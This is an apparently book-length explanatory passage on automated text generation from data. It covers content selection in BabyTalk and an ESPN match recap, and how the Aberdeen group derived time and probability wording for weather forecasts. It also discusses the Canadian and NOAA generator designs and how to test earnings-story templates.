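| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

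Reiter and colleagues trace the worst result to a rule for choosing what to report. BT-45 ranked events by medical importance and gave a low rank to readings it classified as sensor faults. This is sensible when a baby needs treatment, because faulty readings are then only a distraction, but when a sensor is the problem, the rule removes the information the staff need. In one case the human writer mentioned implausible oxygen and carbon dioxide readings and faults in another trace, while BT-45 reported a single spike and no faults. The researchers considered having the program first diagnose whether the staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, but they were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable.

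The same rule could make a text confusing. BT-45 reported that blood oxygen suddenly fell to 8.1 and later that it suddenly fell to 9.3, which is higher. In between, the reading had jumped to 19, which BT-45 had correctly classified as a fault and left out. Participants complained about gaps like this, but not about similar gaps in some of the human texts.

The human writers usually described the temperatures of the baby's core and extremities together, because comparing them is informative. Over the 24 cases, they wrote only three paragraphs that mentioned just one of the two temperatures, while BT-45 wrote 18. In one case where temperature was the main concern, the human text gave an overview, "He is warm centrally", and BT-45 gave only the figure, 36.4. The authors think that the lack of such overviews hurt BT-45 most when nothing needed doing, because there were few events to describe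 instead. Two discourse analysts compared some of the texts and concluded that the human writers were much better at linking events into a coherent story.

These explanations are plausible, but the team came up with them after seeing the scores, and the 24 cases were spread over eight actions, so there were only about three for each. The BT-45 and human texts also had few events in common, with an average overlap of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no shared events) to 1 (identical choices). But BT-45 did no better, relative to the human text, in cases where the two had chosen similar events. Copying a human writer's choice of facts may therefore not be enough to produce a good text, or even necessary.

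A later BabyTalk program wrote parts of the summary that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* describes a two-month trial at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, in which nurses found 90 percent of the summaries understandable, 70 percent accurate and 59 percent helpful.

### Alex Morgan's last match

On 8 September 2024 Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups and an Olympic gold medal with the United States, played the last soccer match of her career. Her team, the San Diego Wave, lost 4-1 to the North Carolina Courage. The goalkeeper saved her penalty, and she left the field after about 15 minutes. The crowd chanted her name while she took off her boots at midfield.

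ESPN's automated recap appeared that evening. According to Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media, the 215-word recap described the goals and named Morgan's teammate Kennedy Wesley as the standout player but did not mention Morgan. The site conceded that the recap might well be entirely accurate. Field Level Media's *Wave fall to Courage in Alex Morgan's farewell match* (2024), a wire report from the same evening, put her farewell in the headline and the first sentence.

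ESPN had introduced the recaps that week to improve coverage of "under-served sports" and give fans content that had not existed before. StatSheet, an American company that generated stories about college teams, had given a similar reason in 2010. According to Marketplace's *Robot sports reporter* (2010), Mr Allen of StatSheet said that at least 200 colleges in the top division got no attention from the large sports media companies, and that adding them cost nothing once the algorithm existed. The argument is good for most matches, but it hardly applies to a farewell before 26,516 people that several newsrooms covered, including ESPN. Its own writer Jeff Kassouf had an article about Morgan on the site, which readers of the automated recap could find through a link in a side menu.

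ESPN had also promised that a human editor would review each recap for quality and accuracy. Awful Announcing could not establish whether the editor had overlooked Morgan's absence from the recap or thought it unimportant. ESPN added her at 8:59 the next morning, about twelve hours after publishing the recap. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and failures involving AI, includes the case.

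The recap left out the saved penalty and the retirement for different reasons. Match data normally include saved penalties, so that omission was a matter of selection, and one could defend it in a 4-1 defeat. The retirement was not an event in the match, so no ranking of goals and shots would have turned it up, although U.S. Soccer (2024) had announced it three days earlier. The program could have found it by checking a list of retirements, debuts and returns from injury before each match, just as a list of stock splits would have prevented the error in the Netflix story. It would also have needed an instruction to mention any player on the list.

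Someone who checked the recap only for false statements would have found nothing wrong with it. Measuring reliability this way can even reward omission, since a program that reports only the final score can make few errors. To detect omissions, someone has to list what the text should contain. An editor who sees only the finished recap has no such list and is less likely to notice a missing name than a wrong one.

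### Asking experts for the rules

Builders need rules such as "mention a player's last match" in advance, though these may look obvious once somebody has broken them. They usually get the rules from experts and collections of past texts. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson had used both, for SumTime-Mousam and for STOP, a program that turned a smoker's answers to a four-page questionnaire into a personal letter about quitting. They found serious flaws in every method they tried.

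Asking experts directly is the quickest way to start. In both projects, the experts supplied a spreadsheet or flowchart that didn't match how people actually wrote. People find it hard to describe the knowledge they use in practice, and a meteorologist isn't necessarily good at designing algorithms. The team still found these first versions valuable because they gave everyone a working program to criticise.

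The team then had experts think aloud while they wrote. One doctor, writing to a man who had quit smoking for several weeks and relapsed, said that people who have tried before are more likely to succeed. The team used this and other sessions to make a rule that certain letters should mention earlier attempts to quit. But the 30 sessions covered only 24 smokers, too few for a population that varies so much. Some smokers who read the letters wanted medical details or a more brutal tone, which no expert had thought to include.

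Experts also disagreed about whether to give practical advice on quitting to smokers who had no plans to quit. The team left the advice out because, according to a psychological theory, it was inappropriate for these smokers. Smokers' comments later suggested that this was a mistake. In a clinical trial, 857 smokers received STOP letters, which worked no better than letters that were the same for everyone.

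The experts disagreed for several reasons. Different letters can work equally well, and there is no good theory for choosing between them. Nobody writes personal letters to smokers for a living, so the five health professionals were still learning how to do it. When the team gave one of them two questionnaires he had written letters from 15 months earlier, he wrote somewhat different letters, and smokers preferred the new ones. The team tried group discussions and relying on a single expert, but neither resolved the differences satisfactorily.

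Texts written by professionals can mislead the designers of a program, because they show what the writers left out but not why. The Aberdeen group had 1,099 texts by professional forecasters to learn from. When the wind changed steadily all day, the forecasters left out the time at which the change would end in 33 percent of cases, more often than they used any single phrase for it. The team therefore programmed SumTime-Mousam to leave it out too. Experts who read the results objected that customers should not have to remember when the forecast period ends. The forecasters had probably been in a hurry, because their customers want forecasts based on the latest data. Leaving out two words may be reasonable for them, but a program gains nothing by it.

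Experts agreed more when Reiter and colleagues showed them finished drafts and asked for corrections. The team suspects this is because people then comment mainly on what they feel sure about. But the corrections tend to be small. One STOP expert said he might have suggested larger changes if somebody had explained the program's reasoning to him instead of only handing him a letter.

The group advises combining the methods and checking each rule against a different kind of source. Forecasters should review rules drawn from the texts, and rules that forecasters propose should be tested against the texts. The corrections that forecasters make in daily use are another source and need the same check. One forecaster deleted the final speed range from a draft in which the wind eased only from 23-28 to 20-25 knots. The team took this as a sign that the program should leave out small changes in speed.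 They may be right, but this could also have been another forecaster who was short of time.

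## Choosing words that readers understand in the same way

A program can pick the right facts and still mislead readers with its wording. On 2 October 2000 a forecaster for offshore oil rigs predicted that the wind two days later would pick up, "veering SW 24-28 by evening". In the weather model's output, the wind did not reach that direction and strength until midnight. This forecaster usually used "by evening" to mean midnight, and read that way the forecast matched the data. A rig worker who took it to mean 18:00 would have expected the strong wind six hours too early.

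That mistake is fairly harmless, since the crew would at worst put off a job for no reason. It is more dangerous if the next forecaster on the rota means 18:00 and the crew, used to the first one, thinks it has until midnight. Reiter (2021) recalls in *NLG drives consistent narratives* that rig workers complained to the Aberdeen group that built SumTime-Mousam that they had to check who had written a forecast to know what "by evening" meant.

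### Five forecasters and "by evening"

Meteorologists have standard terms for cloud cover and rain, but the Aberdeen researchers knew of none for times of day, and forecasters rarely gave a clock time. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus*, Reiter and Sripada compared the forecasters' words with the numbers the forecasters had been looking at to find out what they meant. Their parallel corpus, a collection that pairs texts with their data, held 1,119 forecasts (about 400,000 words) by five professional meteorologists. It included the matching wind predictions for 1,045 of the forecasts.

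A simple program cut each wind statement into phrases and noted the speed, direction and time phrase in each. It then searched that day's predictions for an entry with a speed inside the stated range and a direction within 12 degrees of the stated one. The forecast for 25 October 2000, the day whose wind speeds illustrated segmentation earlier, shows what could happen:

- "Then NNW 24-28 late evening" matched only the midnight entry, so here "late evening" meant midnight.
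- "Backing ESE 16-20 in the morning" matched the entries for both 06:00 and 09:00. (A wind backs when its direction turns anticlockwise and veers when it turns clockwise.) The program chose 06:00, because the 18 knots predicted for that hour lie in the middle of the range.
- "Backing NE early afternoon" matched nothing, since the model had the wind in the east at noon and the east-northeast at 15:00. The forecaster may have been correcting the model, or may have left out a letter. The researchers dropped such phrases.

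The program matched 2,539 of the 3,654 usable phrases to a single hour. Reiter and Sripada tested the method on phrases whose meaning they considered certain, such as "by 0600" and "by midnight", and it gave the expected hour 86 percent of the time. Roughly one match in seven may therefore be wrong. The method also can't distinguish 17:00 from 18:00, because the predictions come at three-hour intervals.

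These are the counts for "by evening". Another nine uses matched other hours.

| Forecaster | Meant 18:00 | Meant 21:00 | Meant midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 4 | 27 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 14 |

Matching errors can't plausibly explain the difference between forecasters 3 and 4. A crew that knew how those two used the phrase could have interpreted their forecasts correctly. Knowing that forecaster 5 had written a forecast would not have helped, because he used the phrase almost equally often for all three hours.

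Other phrases caused much less trouble. The forecasters used "by midday" for noon in 191 of 239 cases, and everyone who regularly used "by midnight" most often meant 00:00. The agreement on "by midnight" is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had assumed that this phrase, among others, was clear when they tested the method.

A corpus records what writers meant, but readers may understand something else, so the group also talked to people who read forecasts. Reiter (2020) reports in *Choosing words to clearly describe data* that writers and readers were split in the same way over whether "by evening" meant 18:00, 21:00 or midnight. In *lexical choice machine learning* (2018), Reiter writes that a minority thought the meaning depended on when the sun set or when people ate their main meal. The corpus gave no sign that the forecasters used the phrase differently in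 different seasons.

Readers also disagree about what words mean outside weather forecasts. Reiter and Sripada asked 21 postgraduates and academics at Aberdeen which of five imaginary people "knows Java", a programming language. All of them said that someone who had merely heard of Java didn't know it, and that someone who could write complex Java programs did. But only 13 of the 21 said that a person knew Java if they could write only programs that stayed within a single class, one of the units that make up a Java program. Readers of staff profiles generated from a company's skills database would disagree in the same way.

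### One phrase for each hour

Reiter and colleagues concluded from these findings that SumTime-Mousam should avoid words that only a few people use and words that people interpret differently. For example, "freshening" appeared in only one forecaster's texts, where it meant a moderate rise in a light wind. The program should also use the remaining words in the same way every day.

Copying the most common human wording doesn't ensure that readers understand it in the same way. Forecasters most often wrote "by midday" for a change at 09:00, and also for a change at noon. Reiter and colleagues found a simpler version of the problem in how forecasters wrote low wind speeds. The most common form was "5" for five knots and "06" for six. A program that followed the majority would have mixed the two styles in one forecast, which no forecaster did. The majorities differed because the forecasters who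 preferred leading zeros also preferred even numbers. The team let the customer choose the style.

Verbs were even harder. The researchers tried to learn when forecasters described a falling wind as "easing", "decreasing" or "falling", using a program that derives rules from examples. Its rules chose the wrong verb in 25 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for always choosing "easing". The size of the drop mattered for some forecasters, but only the date predicted forecaster 5's choice, as if he had changed his habits in the spring of 2001. One forecaster said he used "easing" only for light winds, and another said he used it only for strong ones.

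The group chose one time phrase for each three-hour step after comparing the corpus with experts' suggestions. Sripada and colleagues list the phrases. The last column of the table adds the hour that human forecasters most often meant by each one.

| Time of change | Program's phrase | Forecasters' usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | by midnight | 00:00 |
| 03:00 | after midnight | 06:00 |
| 06:00 | by early morning | 03:00 |
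| 09:00 | by morning | 06:00 |
| 12:00 | by midday | 12:00 |
| 15:00 | by mid afternoon | 15:00 |
| 18:00 | by early evening | 18:00 |
| 21:00 | by evening | 00:00 |

A forecast from June 2002 illustrates the rule. The weather model predicted a wind from the west-southwest at 10 knots at 06:00, from the southwest at 18:00, and from the south-southwest at 21:00 and midnight. SumTime-Mousam generated the text "WSW 8-13 gradually backing SW by early evening and SSW by midnight". It gave the 10 knots as the range 8-13 and used "backing" because the wind direction moved anticlockwise. Following the table, it wrote 18:00 as "by early evening" and 00:00 as "by midnight".

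The wind had already reached the south-southwest at 21:00. The program gave a time three hours later, presumably because segmentation reports the ends of trends. The sentence is still true, and readers can tell which hours it refers to. For a change at midnight, the five forecasters' favourite phrases were "later" (two of them), "by late evening", "by midnight" and "in evening".

However, the table does not fully follow the design rule, because only four of the eight phrases carry the forecasters' usual meaning. Two of the mismatches, at 03:00 and 06:00, matter less because only one forecaster regularly used each phrase. The 21:00 entry is harder to defend, because it keeps "by evening", the phrase that had caused the confusion, and gives it a meaning that accounts for only 40 of its 236 uses. "By mid evening" looks like a better choice, since the forecaster who used it regularly meant 21:00.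 The builders needed eight phrases that run in a sensible order through the day, and English has few of them. Forecasters often used "later" or "soon" for changes at 03:00, and the researchers wondered if this was because there is no common phrase for that hour.

The table does guarantee consistency, which helps people who read many forecasts. A rig crew that sees the program's text every day can learn that "by evening" means 21:00, as long as the forecasters who post-edit the drafts don't change the time phrases. For people who read only one text and have no chance to learn, Reiter and Sripada advise keeping to words that everyone is likely to share. An expert on the smoking letters had given them similar advice.

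They also suggest adding information that would be unnecessary if everybody understood words in the same way. If two people disagree about which of two books is red, "the thin red book" still identifies the right one. In a forecast, the obvious addition is the clock time, as in "by early evening (18:00)". This adds a few characters and makes most of the table unnecessary. They also considered a more exact approach, which would weigh the chance that a reader misunderstands a word against the harm this would do. They doubted that anyone could quantify the harm, because nobody knows in enough detail what each reader will do with a forecast.

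### What 73 forecast readers preferred

In 2005 the group published a test of whether the program's wording suited its intended readers. *NLG Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides by Reiter, summarises the design and results. For each of five sets of weather data, the researchers used a text by SumTime-Mousam, one by a human forecaster, and a hybrid in which the program worded the human forecaster's content. The 73 participants, all regular readers of marine forecasts, each saw two of the three versions of a forecast and said which was more appropriate, more accurate and easier to read.

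The p value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if readers had no preference. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously when its p value is below 0.05.

| Question | Version set against the human text | Preferred that version | Preferred the human text | Saw no difference | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | Hybrid | 51% | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 |
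| Easier to read | Program's text | 41% | 36% | 23% | above 0.1 |
| More accurate | Hybrid | 45% | 36% | 19% | above 0.1 |
| More accurate | Program's text | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| More appropriate | Hybrid | 38% | 28% | 34% | above 0.1 |
| More appropriate | Program's text | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |

The hybrid has the same content as the human text, so any preference between them must come from the wording. Readers found the program's wording easier to read by three to one, the clearest result in the table. They did not clearly find it more accurate or more appropriate.

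When the program also chose the content, readers thought its texts more accurate and more appropriate than the human-written ones, but no longer clearly easier to read, although the wording followed the same rules. The program's choice of facts may have made the texts seem more precise but also harder to read. Reiter and colleagues credit the preference for the program's texts partly to better word choice, but the figures support this mainly for ease of reading. They also suggest that this may have been the first evaluation in which generated texts did better than human ones.

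"More accurate" in this table is the readers' opinion. Readers may call a text accurate because it gives more numbers or sounds more definite, so they could rate a consistent program as accurate and still get the hour wrong. The ratings also don't show whether the predicted weather arrived. Five days of data are too few to cover many kinds of weather.

The forecasters wrote against the clock, and with a spare half hour they might have written better texts. Beating them still shows that the program was good enough for the job, which is what the customers cared about.

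Readers of news stories have judged automated text less favourably. In *Stay Human*, McCormick describes a study from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in which more than 3,000 British news readers each rated one of 24 texts, half of them by journalists. Readers found the automated articles harder to understand, complained of inappropriate, difficult or unusual words, and were less satisfied with how the articles handled numbers. The two results are compatible, because rig staff read marine forecasts as part of their job and want them terse, and the Aberdeen group had spent years studying the words of one small trade. General readers have no such training, and few publishers put that much work into vocabulary.

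### Words that apply by degree

The Aberdeen rules use sharp cutoffs to decide when each word applies. A fuzzy set instead lets a word apply to a value by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose "mostly cloudy" applies completely when clouds cover at least 75 percent of the sky, and not at all when they cover 50 percent or less. At 65 percent it applies to degree 0.6, because 65 is three fifths of the way from 50 to 75. With a sharp cutoff at 65, a tiny change in the data could change the word even though the sky would look the same.

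The program that Ramos-Soto and colleagues built for the Galician weather agency produces forecasts for four days, each divided into morning, afternoon and night. It sorts the sky in each of these twelve periods into clear, partly cloudy or very cloudy, with sharp boundaries between the categories. For time and quantity it uses fuzzy sets, so a period can belong partly to the "beginning" of the forecast and partly to its middle.

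For each part of the forecast, the program adds up the degrees of all the periods with a given kind of sky and chooses the kind with the highest score. In the worked example, the middle scores 3.43 for very cloudy, 1.72 for partly cloudy and 0.29 for clear, so the program describes it as very cloudy. Partly cloudy has the highest score for the beginning, with 3.1, and clear has the highest for the end, with 3. The text then describes the three parts in order.

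If the winning score in any part is below 3, no kind of sky dominates there. The program then leaves out the order of events and describes how much of each kind of sky to expect, using "occasional", "relevant" and "predominant". In a second example, the share of the twelve periods with clear skies counts as "occasional" to degree 0.75 and as "relevant" to degree 0.25, so the program picks "occasional".

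This handles borderline cases more smoothly than fixed limits, but readers don't see the degrees, so they can't tell whether the word "occasionally" in a forecast of clear skies fitted to degree 0.75 or 1. The score of 3 is also a fixed cutoff, so a small change in the data can still replace one description with a quite different one.

The larger weakness is how researchers define the fuzzy sets. In *Fuzzy Sets Across the Natural Language Generation Pipeline*, Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and Barro (2016) admit that researchers in their field have usually defined the terms themselves and then asked experts to judge the finished text, as they did with their own Galician system. They recommend deriving the definitions from collections of texts and data, as the Aberdeen group did, or from experiments with readers. They would use fuzzy sets only for terms that experts can't define exactly or don't agree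 on.

Vagueness and disagreement are different problems, though, and fuzzy sets suit the first much better. Together, the five forecasters used "by evening" 77 times for 18:00, 40 times for 21:00 and 110 times for midnight. A fuzzy set fitted to these counts would have peaks at 18:00 and midnight, so a program that used it would reproduce the forecasters' disagreement. Reiter and Sripada describe an experiment that supports this distinction. The logician Rohit Parikh showed people coloured squares and asked whether they were red or blue. People disagreed, even when he let them answer by degree.

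### "Likely" and "possible"

Forecasts also need words for how sure they are, and readers interpret these about as differently as they do "by evening". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects figures from several older studies. People in a 1967 study took "likely" to mean a 72 percent chance on average. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 percent, so about a quarter of the people put the word below 55 and another quarter above 85. If a program writes "rain likely" for a 70 percent chance, readers' estimates will be about right on average, but many will be far off.

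Readers disagree even more about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people, who on average take the word to mean a probability of about 37 percent. But they fall into two groups, one that puts it close to zero and one that puts it near 50 percent, so perhaps hardly anyone takes it to mean 37 percent. Under the Aberdeen design rule, a text generator should not use the word.

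Readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites either. In the benchmark, the average figures for the two words add up to 85, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100. Suppose the data give a one in four chance of rain. A program could write "rain is unlikely" or "dry weather is likely". On these averages, readers of the second sentence would put the chance of rain 15 points higher than readers of the first, so a program that alternates between the two for variety would change the chance of rain that readers understand.

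Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 large language models to give a number for each of eleven such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher numbers than people do. They put "possible" at about 51. If a model writes "possible" to mean an even chance, many readers will think the event is considerably less likely.

A table matching words to percentages can't ensure that readers understand a forecast in the same way, because people interpret the same word differently depending on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read a probability word as a higher chance when the event was common. With frequency held constant, they also read it as a higher chance when the consequences were severe. "Snow likely" may therefore suggest a smaller chance in a town that rarely sees snow than in one that gets it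 every winter, even if the program applies the same threshold in both.

Official definitions don't help readers who have never seen them. Medicine leaflets in the European Union call a side effect "common" if it affects 1 to 10 percent of patients. Reiter cites the psychologist Dianne Berry, who found that many people take the word to mean about 50 percent. Someone who believes half of all patients get a nasty side effect may refuse a drug they need.

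The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word. In a sample forecast for 24 October 2000, the human forecasters at Weathernews already did this for lightning, the only hazard they described as a risk. They gave it as "moderate (50-60 per cent)", a figure that few readers would have guessed from "moderate" alone.

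## Writing with templates and grammar rules

Once a program has its facts and words, hand-written rules can turn them into sentences in two ways. A grammar-based generator starts from an abstract description of the content and applies general rules of the language, such as where the verb goes and when a repeated subject can be dropped. A template generator stores nearly finished sentences, and its rules only choose a sentence and fill the slots. The two overlap in practice, because a template with enough conditions contains a fair amount of grammar.

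### From a weather map to English and French

FoG, the program that Environment Canada began using daily in the early 1990s, grew out of a prototype named RAREAS. Kittredge, Polguère and Goldberg built RAREAS in five months to write marine forecasts for Arctic waters east of Baffin Island, as they describe in *Synthesizing Weather Forecasts from Formatted Data*. Its input was a short list of coded predictions. In the paper's example for Frobisher Bay, the wind is light at midnight and then changes four times.

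| Local time | Direction (degrees) | Speed (knots) | Words in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 140 | 15 | "becoming southeasterly 15 early Tuesday morning" |
| 15:00 | 90 | 30 | "backing and strengthening to easterly 30 Tuesday afternoon" |
| 21:00 | 50 | 35 | "strengthening to northeasterly gales 35 Tuesday evening" |
| 09:00 next day | 20 | 40 | "becoming gale force northerlies" |

RAREAS first checked the numbers against stored facts about geography and climate, filled gaps with default values, and looked for dangers missing from the input. For example, it calculated the risk of freezing spray from the wind speed, the air temperature and the usual water temperature for that region and season. Then it merged neighbouring areas with similar weather and dropped the numbers it no longer needed. The forecast omits the input air temperature of −1 because RAREAS needed it only to calculate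 the spray risk.

The program then used rules to choose the words. It chose "backing" because a turn from 140 to 90 degrees is anticlockwise, and "gales" because the wind was 35 knots. The next turn, from 90 to 50 degrees, is also anticlockwise, but the forecast does not repeat "backing", probably because the program could replace a precise word with a more general one to avoid repetition. The wind came first because it matters most to ships. Visibility came last, although it is nearly as important, because it depends on the fog and snow that the earlier sentences describe.

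The example also contains an error in its input, which lists 16 October 1985, a Wednesday, as a Monday. The finished forecast repeats the error in its heading. This was presumably a slip in a simplified example, but the plausibility checks evidently did not test whether the weekday matched the date.

Kittredge and his co-authors noticed that human forecasters seemed to be vaguer about the timing of more distant events. A forecaster might write "late Tuesday afternoon" for a change that was close but just "Tuesday afternoon" for one further away, probably because the timing of distant events is harder to predict. RAREAS included rules that did the same. SumTime-Mousam later used one phrase for each hour instead. The RAREAS policy conveys uncertainty better, but only to readers who notice that the missing "late" means something.

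Environment Canada had been translating its English forecasts into French with a program called METEO, which failed on some sentences because of typing errors or a forecaster's irregular grammar. RAREAS could produce French without translation because only its last three steps depended on the language. A second version added French output in 1987.

FoG applied the same idea to forecasters' daily work. *Bilingual Generation of Weather Forecasts in an Operations Environment*, by Bourbeau, Carcagno and colleagues, describes how the program produces a forecast. The forecaster first corrects charts of the predicted weather by hand on a screen. FoG then reads values off the corrected charts at points chosen in advance to represent each sea area. One reading every three hours gives nine values for a day, but a forecast has room for only three or four events.

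FoG identified the conditions that called for a warning before it smoothed the data, so smoothing could not make it miss a short gale. It then kept only the significant changes and grouped areas with similar weather. Whether a change was significant depended partly on the vocabulary. If "northeasterly" covers directions from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees, a turn from 50 to 80 degrees changes the word to "easterly", while a turn from 25 to 55 degrees does not. Bourbeau and colleagues note that people are more likely to judge a 30-degree change significant when it changes the word, although the shift is the same for a ship.

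The program then built what its builders called an interlingua, a description of each sentence that belongs to neither English nor French. It records, for instance, that a wind strengthens to a given speed at a given time. One set of grammar rules turned this description into an English sentence, and another turned it into a French one. This worked because forecasters in the two languages divide and order their sentences in almost the same way. The builders doubted that it would work for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic whose speakers conceive of weather differently.

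### Why Environment Canada replaced FoG

By 1994 FoG was generating roughly half of Canada's marine forecast text. Kittredge and colleagues reported that year that meteorologists were very receptive to the program and gave less thought to wording than before. They also acknowledged what it could not do.

To keep costs down, the team had left out rare sentences that required deep meteorological reasoning, such as a remark that fog would lift as the wind increased or that winds would be stronger inside fjords. Over time, users pressed for some of these sentences because leaving them out could be dangerous. An unexpectedly high wind in an Arctic fjord, for example, matters a great deal to a ship there.

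The team had also planned to vary the wording but dropped the idea, because forecasters either followed a pattern that a rule could capture or firmly preferred one version. The finished program therefore had only one way of saying each thing. For example, forecasters used both "strengthen" and "increase" for a rising wind, so the team set a fixed wind speed at which the program switched from one word to the other.

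Forecasters kept requesting changes to FoG. They introduced new subjects, such as ultraviolet warnings, and found better wording for old ones. Each office also had its own habits, so the team ended up maintaining local variants. Ehud Reiter, who worked for FoG's maker CoGenTex from 1993 to 1995, writes in Arria's *FoG* (2022) that the program fell out of use in 1995. He believes this was largely because nobody at Environment Canada could modify it, so every change had to go through CoGenTex.

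FoG's replacement confirms part of this diagnosis. *A new marine forecast text generator built on a graphical depiction database* (Driedger, Greaves and colleagues, 2000) describes a program with simple, ad hoc grammar rules. Administrators at the weather offices could change its place names and word choices after very little training. The paper was still presenting the program as FoG's successor five years after the date Reiter gives, so some offices may have kept FoG for longer. Driedger and colleagues insist that they were not rejecting linguistic theory, but they gave up some of it so that users could adjust the program.

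### Simpler rules that staff can change

SCRIBE, the other Canadian system, has been in use for much longer. Its rules reduce a series of predicted winds to a few "concepts", each of which becomes a phrase. Marcoux and colleagues explain that the marine version merges similar winds until those that remain differ by more than 8 knots or only five are left. It then rounds their directions to the nearest 45 degrees and their speeds to the nearest 5 knots.

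The difference between two winds depends on both speed and direction. It is the distance between the tips of two arrows that start at the same point, each pointing along its wind with a length that represents the speed. Two 10-knot winds from the south and the southwest differ by 7.7 knots, so SCRIBE can merge them. At 20 knots, the same change of direction gives a difference of 15.3 knots, so the forecast keeps both. The rule therefore gives a change of direction more weight in strong winds, when it matters more.

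According to *SCRIBE* (Jones, 2007), Environment Canada's forecasters stopped editing the text of public forecasts after the SCRIBE program began producing them in July 2005. They correct the weather data instead, and the program produces the English text, the French text and the website icons from the corrected file. Every version therefore includes the correction, and the English and French texts cannot contradict each other. However, forecasters cannot add information that the data format has no field for, such as a local effect in one valley.

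The Meteorological Service of Canada's *Weather Elements on Grid based on the Global Deterministic Prediction System [experimental]* (2025) explains why, after nearly three decades of SCRIBE, the service wants to replace the tables of predictions that feed the program. The tables cover a limited number of places. According to the document, their rules "hinder scientific innovation", make poor use of modern weather models and can force forecasters to intervene often. Gagnon, Gheti and Barszcz's *Transforming Forecast Production at MSC* (2026) describes the continuing move to a grid that covers the whole country, with more automation. Neither document objects to SCRIBE's rules for writing sentences.

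The most explicit argument for simple rules comes from a program commissioned in the early 2000s by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), also from CoGenTex. NOAA publishes water levels, currents and winds for about a dozen estuaries and updates them every six minutes, and the program was to summarise these tables in a paragraph. Bethem, Burton and colleagues explain in *Generation of Real-Time Narrative Summaries for Real-Time Water Levels and Meteorological Observations* that earlier generators, including FoG, used several layers of linguistic description that only people with some training in computational linguistics could maintain. NOAA required a program that its own staff could maintain.

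The builders therefore separated the limits, the words and the grammar rules, which a template usually mixes together. One file sets the limits for seven wind levels, including calm and breezy. Another gives the word for each level, so an administrator can change "calm" to "still" without editing any rules. The rules only arrange the pieces, starting from general patterns and adding special ones for particular data. A final pass adds words like "and" and "also" where two sentences belong together.

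The team had full summaries three months after the project began. One described winds in San Francisco Bay as "breezy from the Northeast, except at Alameda, which has light winds". It used simulated data, which let the builders test extreme weather without waiting for it. Simulated data are better for testing the sentences than for testing the limits on the numbers, though. The same summary gives the clearance under the Golden Gate Bridge as 25 feet, when it is actually about 220 feet.

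The speed of the work is good evidence that simple rules are quick to write. The claim that they are easier to maintain was still a prediction, because the program was a prototype that NOAA's staff had not yet had to maintain. FoG's history supports this prediction better than the prototype does. Keeping the limits separate from the words also creates a risk. If one person lowers the limit for "breezy" and another later changes the word to "windy", both edits may look harmless, but the summary will call a light wind windy.

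### Counting the outputs of an earnings template

Templates look easier to test than a grammar, because anyone can read them. The difficulty is the number of texts they can produce. A newsroom that wanted three sentences about each company's results, much like the Associated Press stories, might start with this:

- [Company] reported a quarterly profit of [amount], [up from / down from / unchanged from] [amount] a year earlier.
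- The result [beat / matched / missed] analysts' forecasts.
- The company's shares have [risen / fallen / stayed level] since the beginning of the year.

Each sentence has one condition with three outcomes, so the template produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different texts, not counting the names and amounts. An editor could read them all in less than an hour. But some companies lose money, so this year's result can compare with last year's in eight ways, leaving aside results of exactly zero: a profit can grow, shrink or stay the same, so can a loss, and a company can move from loss to profit or from profit to loss. Some small companies also have no analysts' forecast or no share price from January, and the template should then drop the sentence that uses the missing figure.

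| Version of the template | Result | Forecast | Shares | Different texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rises and falls | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| With "no change" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| With losses | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| With missing forecasts or prices | 8 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| With two wordings for every sentence | 16 | 7 | 7 | 784 |

The last row has 7 rather than 8 in two columns because a missing sentence has only one wording. With that many versions, no editor will read them all, and a real template has more than three sentences.

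A template with three independent sentences, each with a version for up, down and level, can produce 27 texts, but three test companies are enough to run every branch once: one with everything up, one with everything down and one with everything level. Joining two sentences to make the story flow can introduce errors that these tests miss. If the template joins the profit and forecast sentences with a fixed "and", the three test companies give "Profit rose and beat forecasts", "Profit fell and missed forecasts" and "Profit was unchanged and matched forecasts", which all read well. But a company whose profit rises by less than analysts expected gets "Profit rose and missed forecasts", where "and" should be "but". Nine test companies, chosen so that every pair of outcomes occurs at least once, would expose the error.

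Some branches produce wrong statements because of the arithmetic. The usual formula for a percentage change subtracts the old figure from the new one and divides by the old one. For a company that lost $1 million last year and earned $1 million this year, it gives (1 − (−1)) ÷ (−1), or −2, and the template would report that the result was down 200 percent. Rounding causes less obvious errors. Arria warns users of its software that a rise from $3.6 million to $3.9 million can come out as an increase "from $4M to $4M". Comparing the rounded figures avoids this, but the story would then describe a rise of 8 percent as no change.

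Reiter (2018), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in NLG*, gives an even simpler sentence, "Sales increased in N countries", which needs separate treatment when the number is zero or one, and perhaps when it is small enough to spell out. He applies a rule of thumb from software engineering, that 20 percent of the code handles 80 percent of cases and the rest handles the unusual ones. How many unusual cases are worth handling depends on how the text will be used. A draft that a person will edit can contain an occasional oddity, but errors add up across a text. If each of the three earnings sentences is right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 3 percent of the stories contain a mistake. A service that produces 3,500 stories a quarter would have about a hundred stories with mistakes each quarter.

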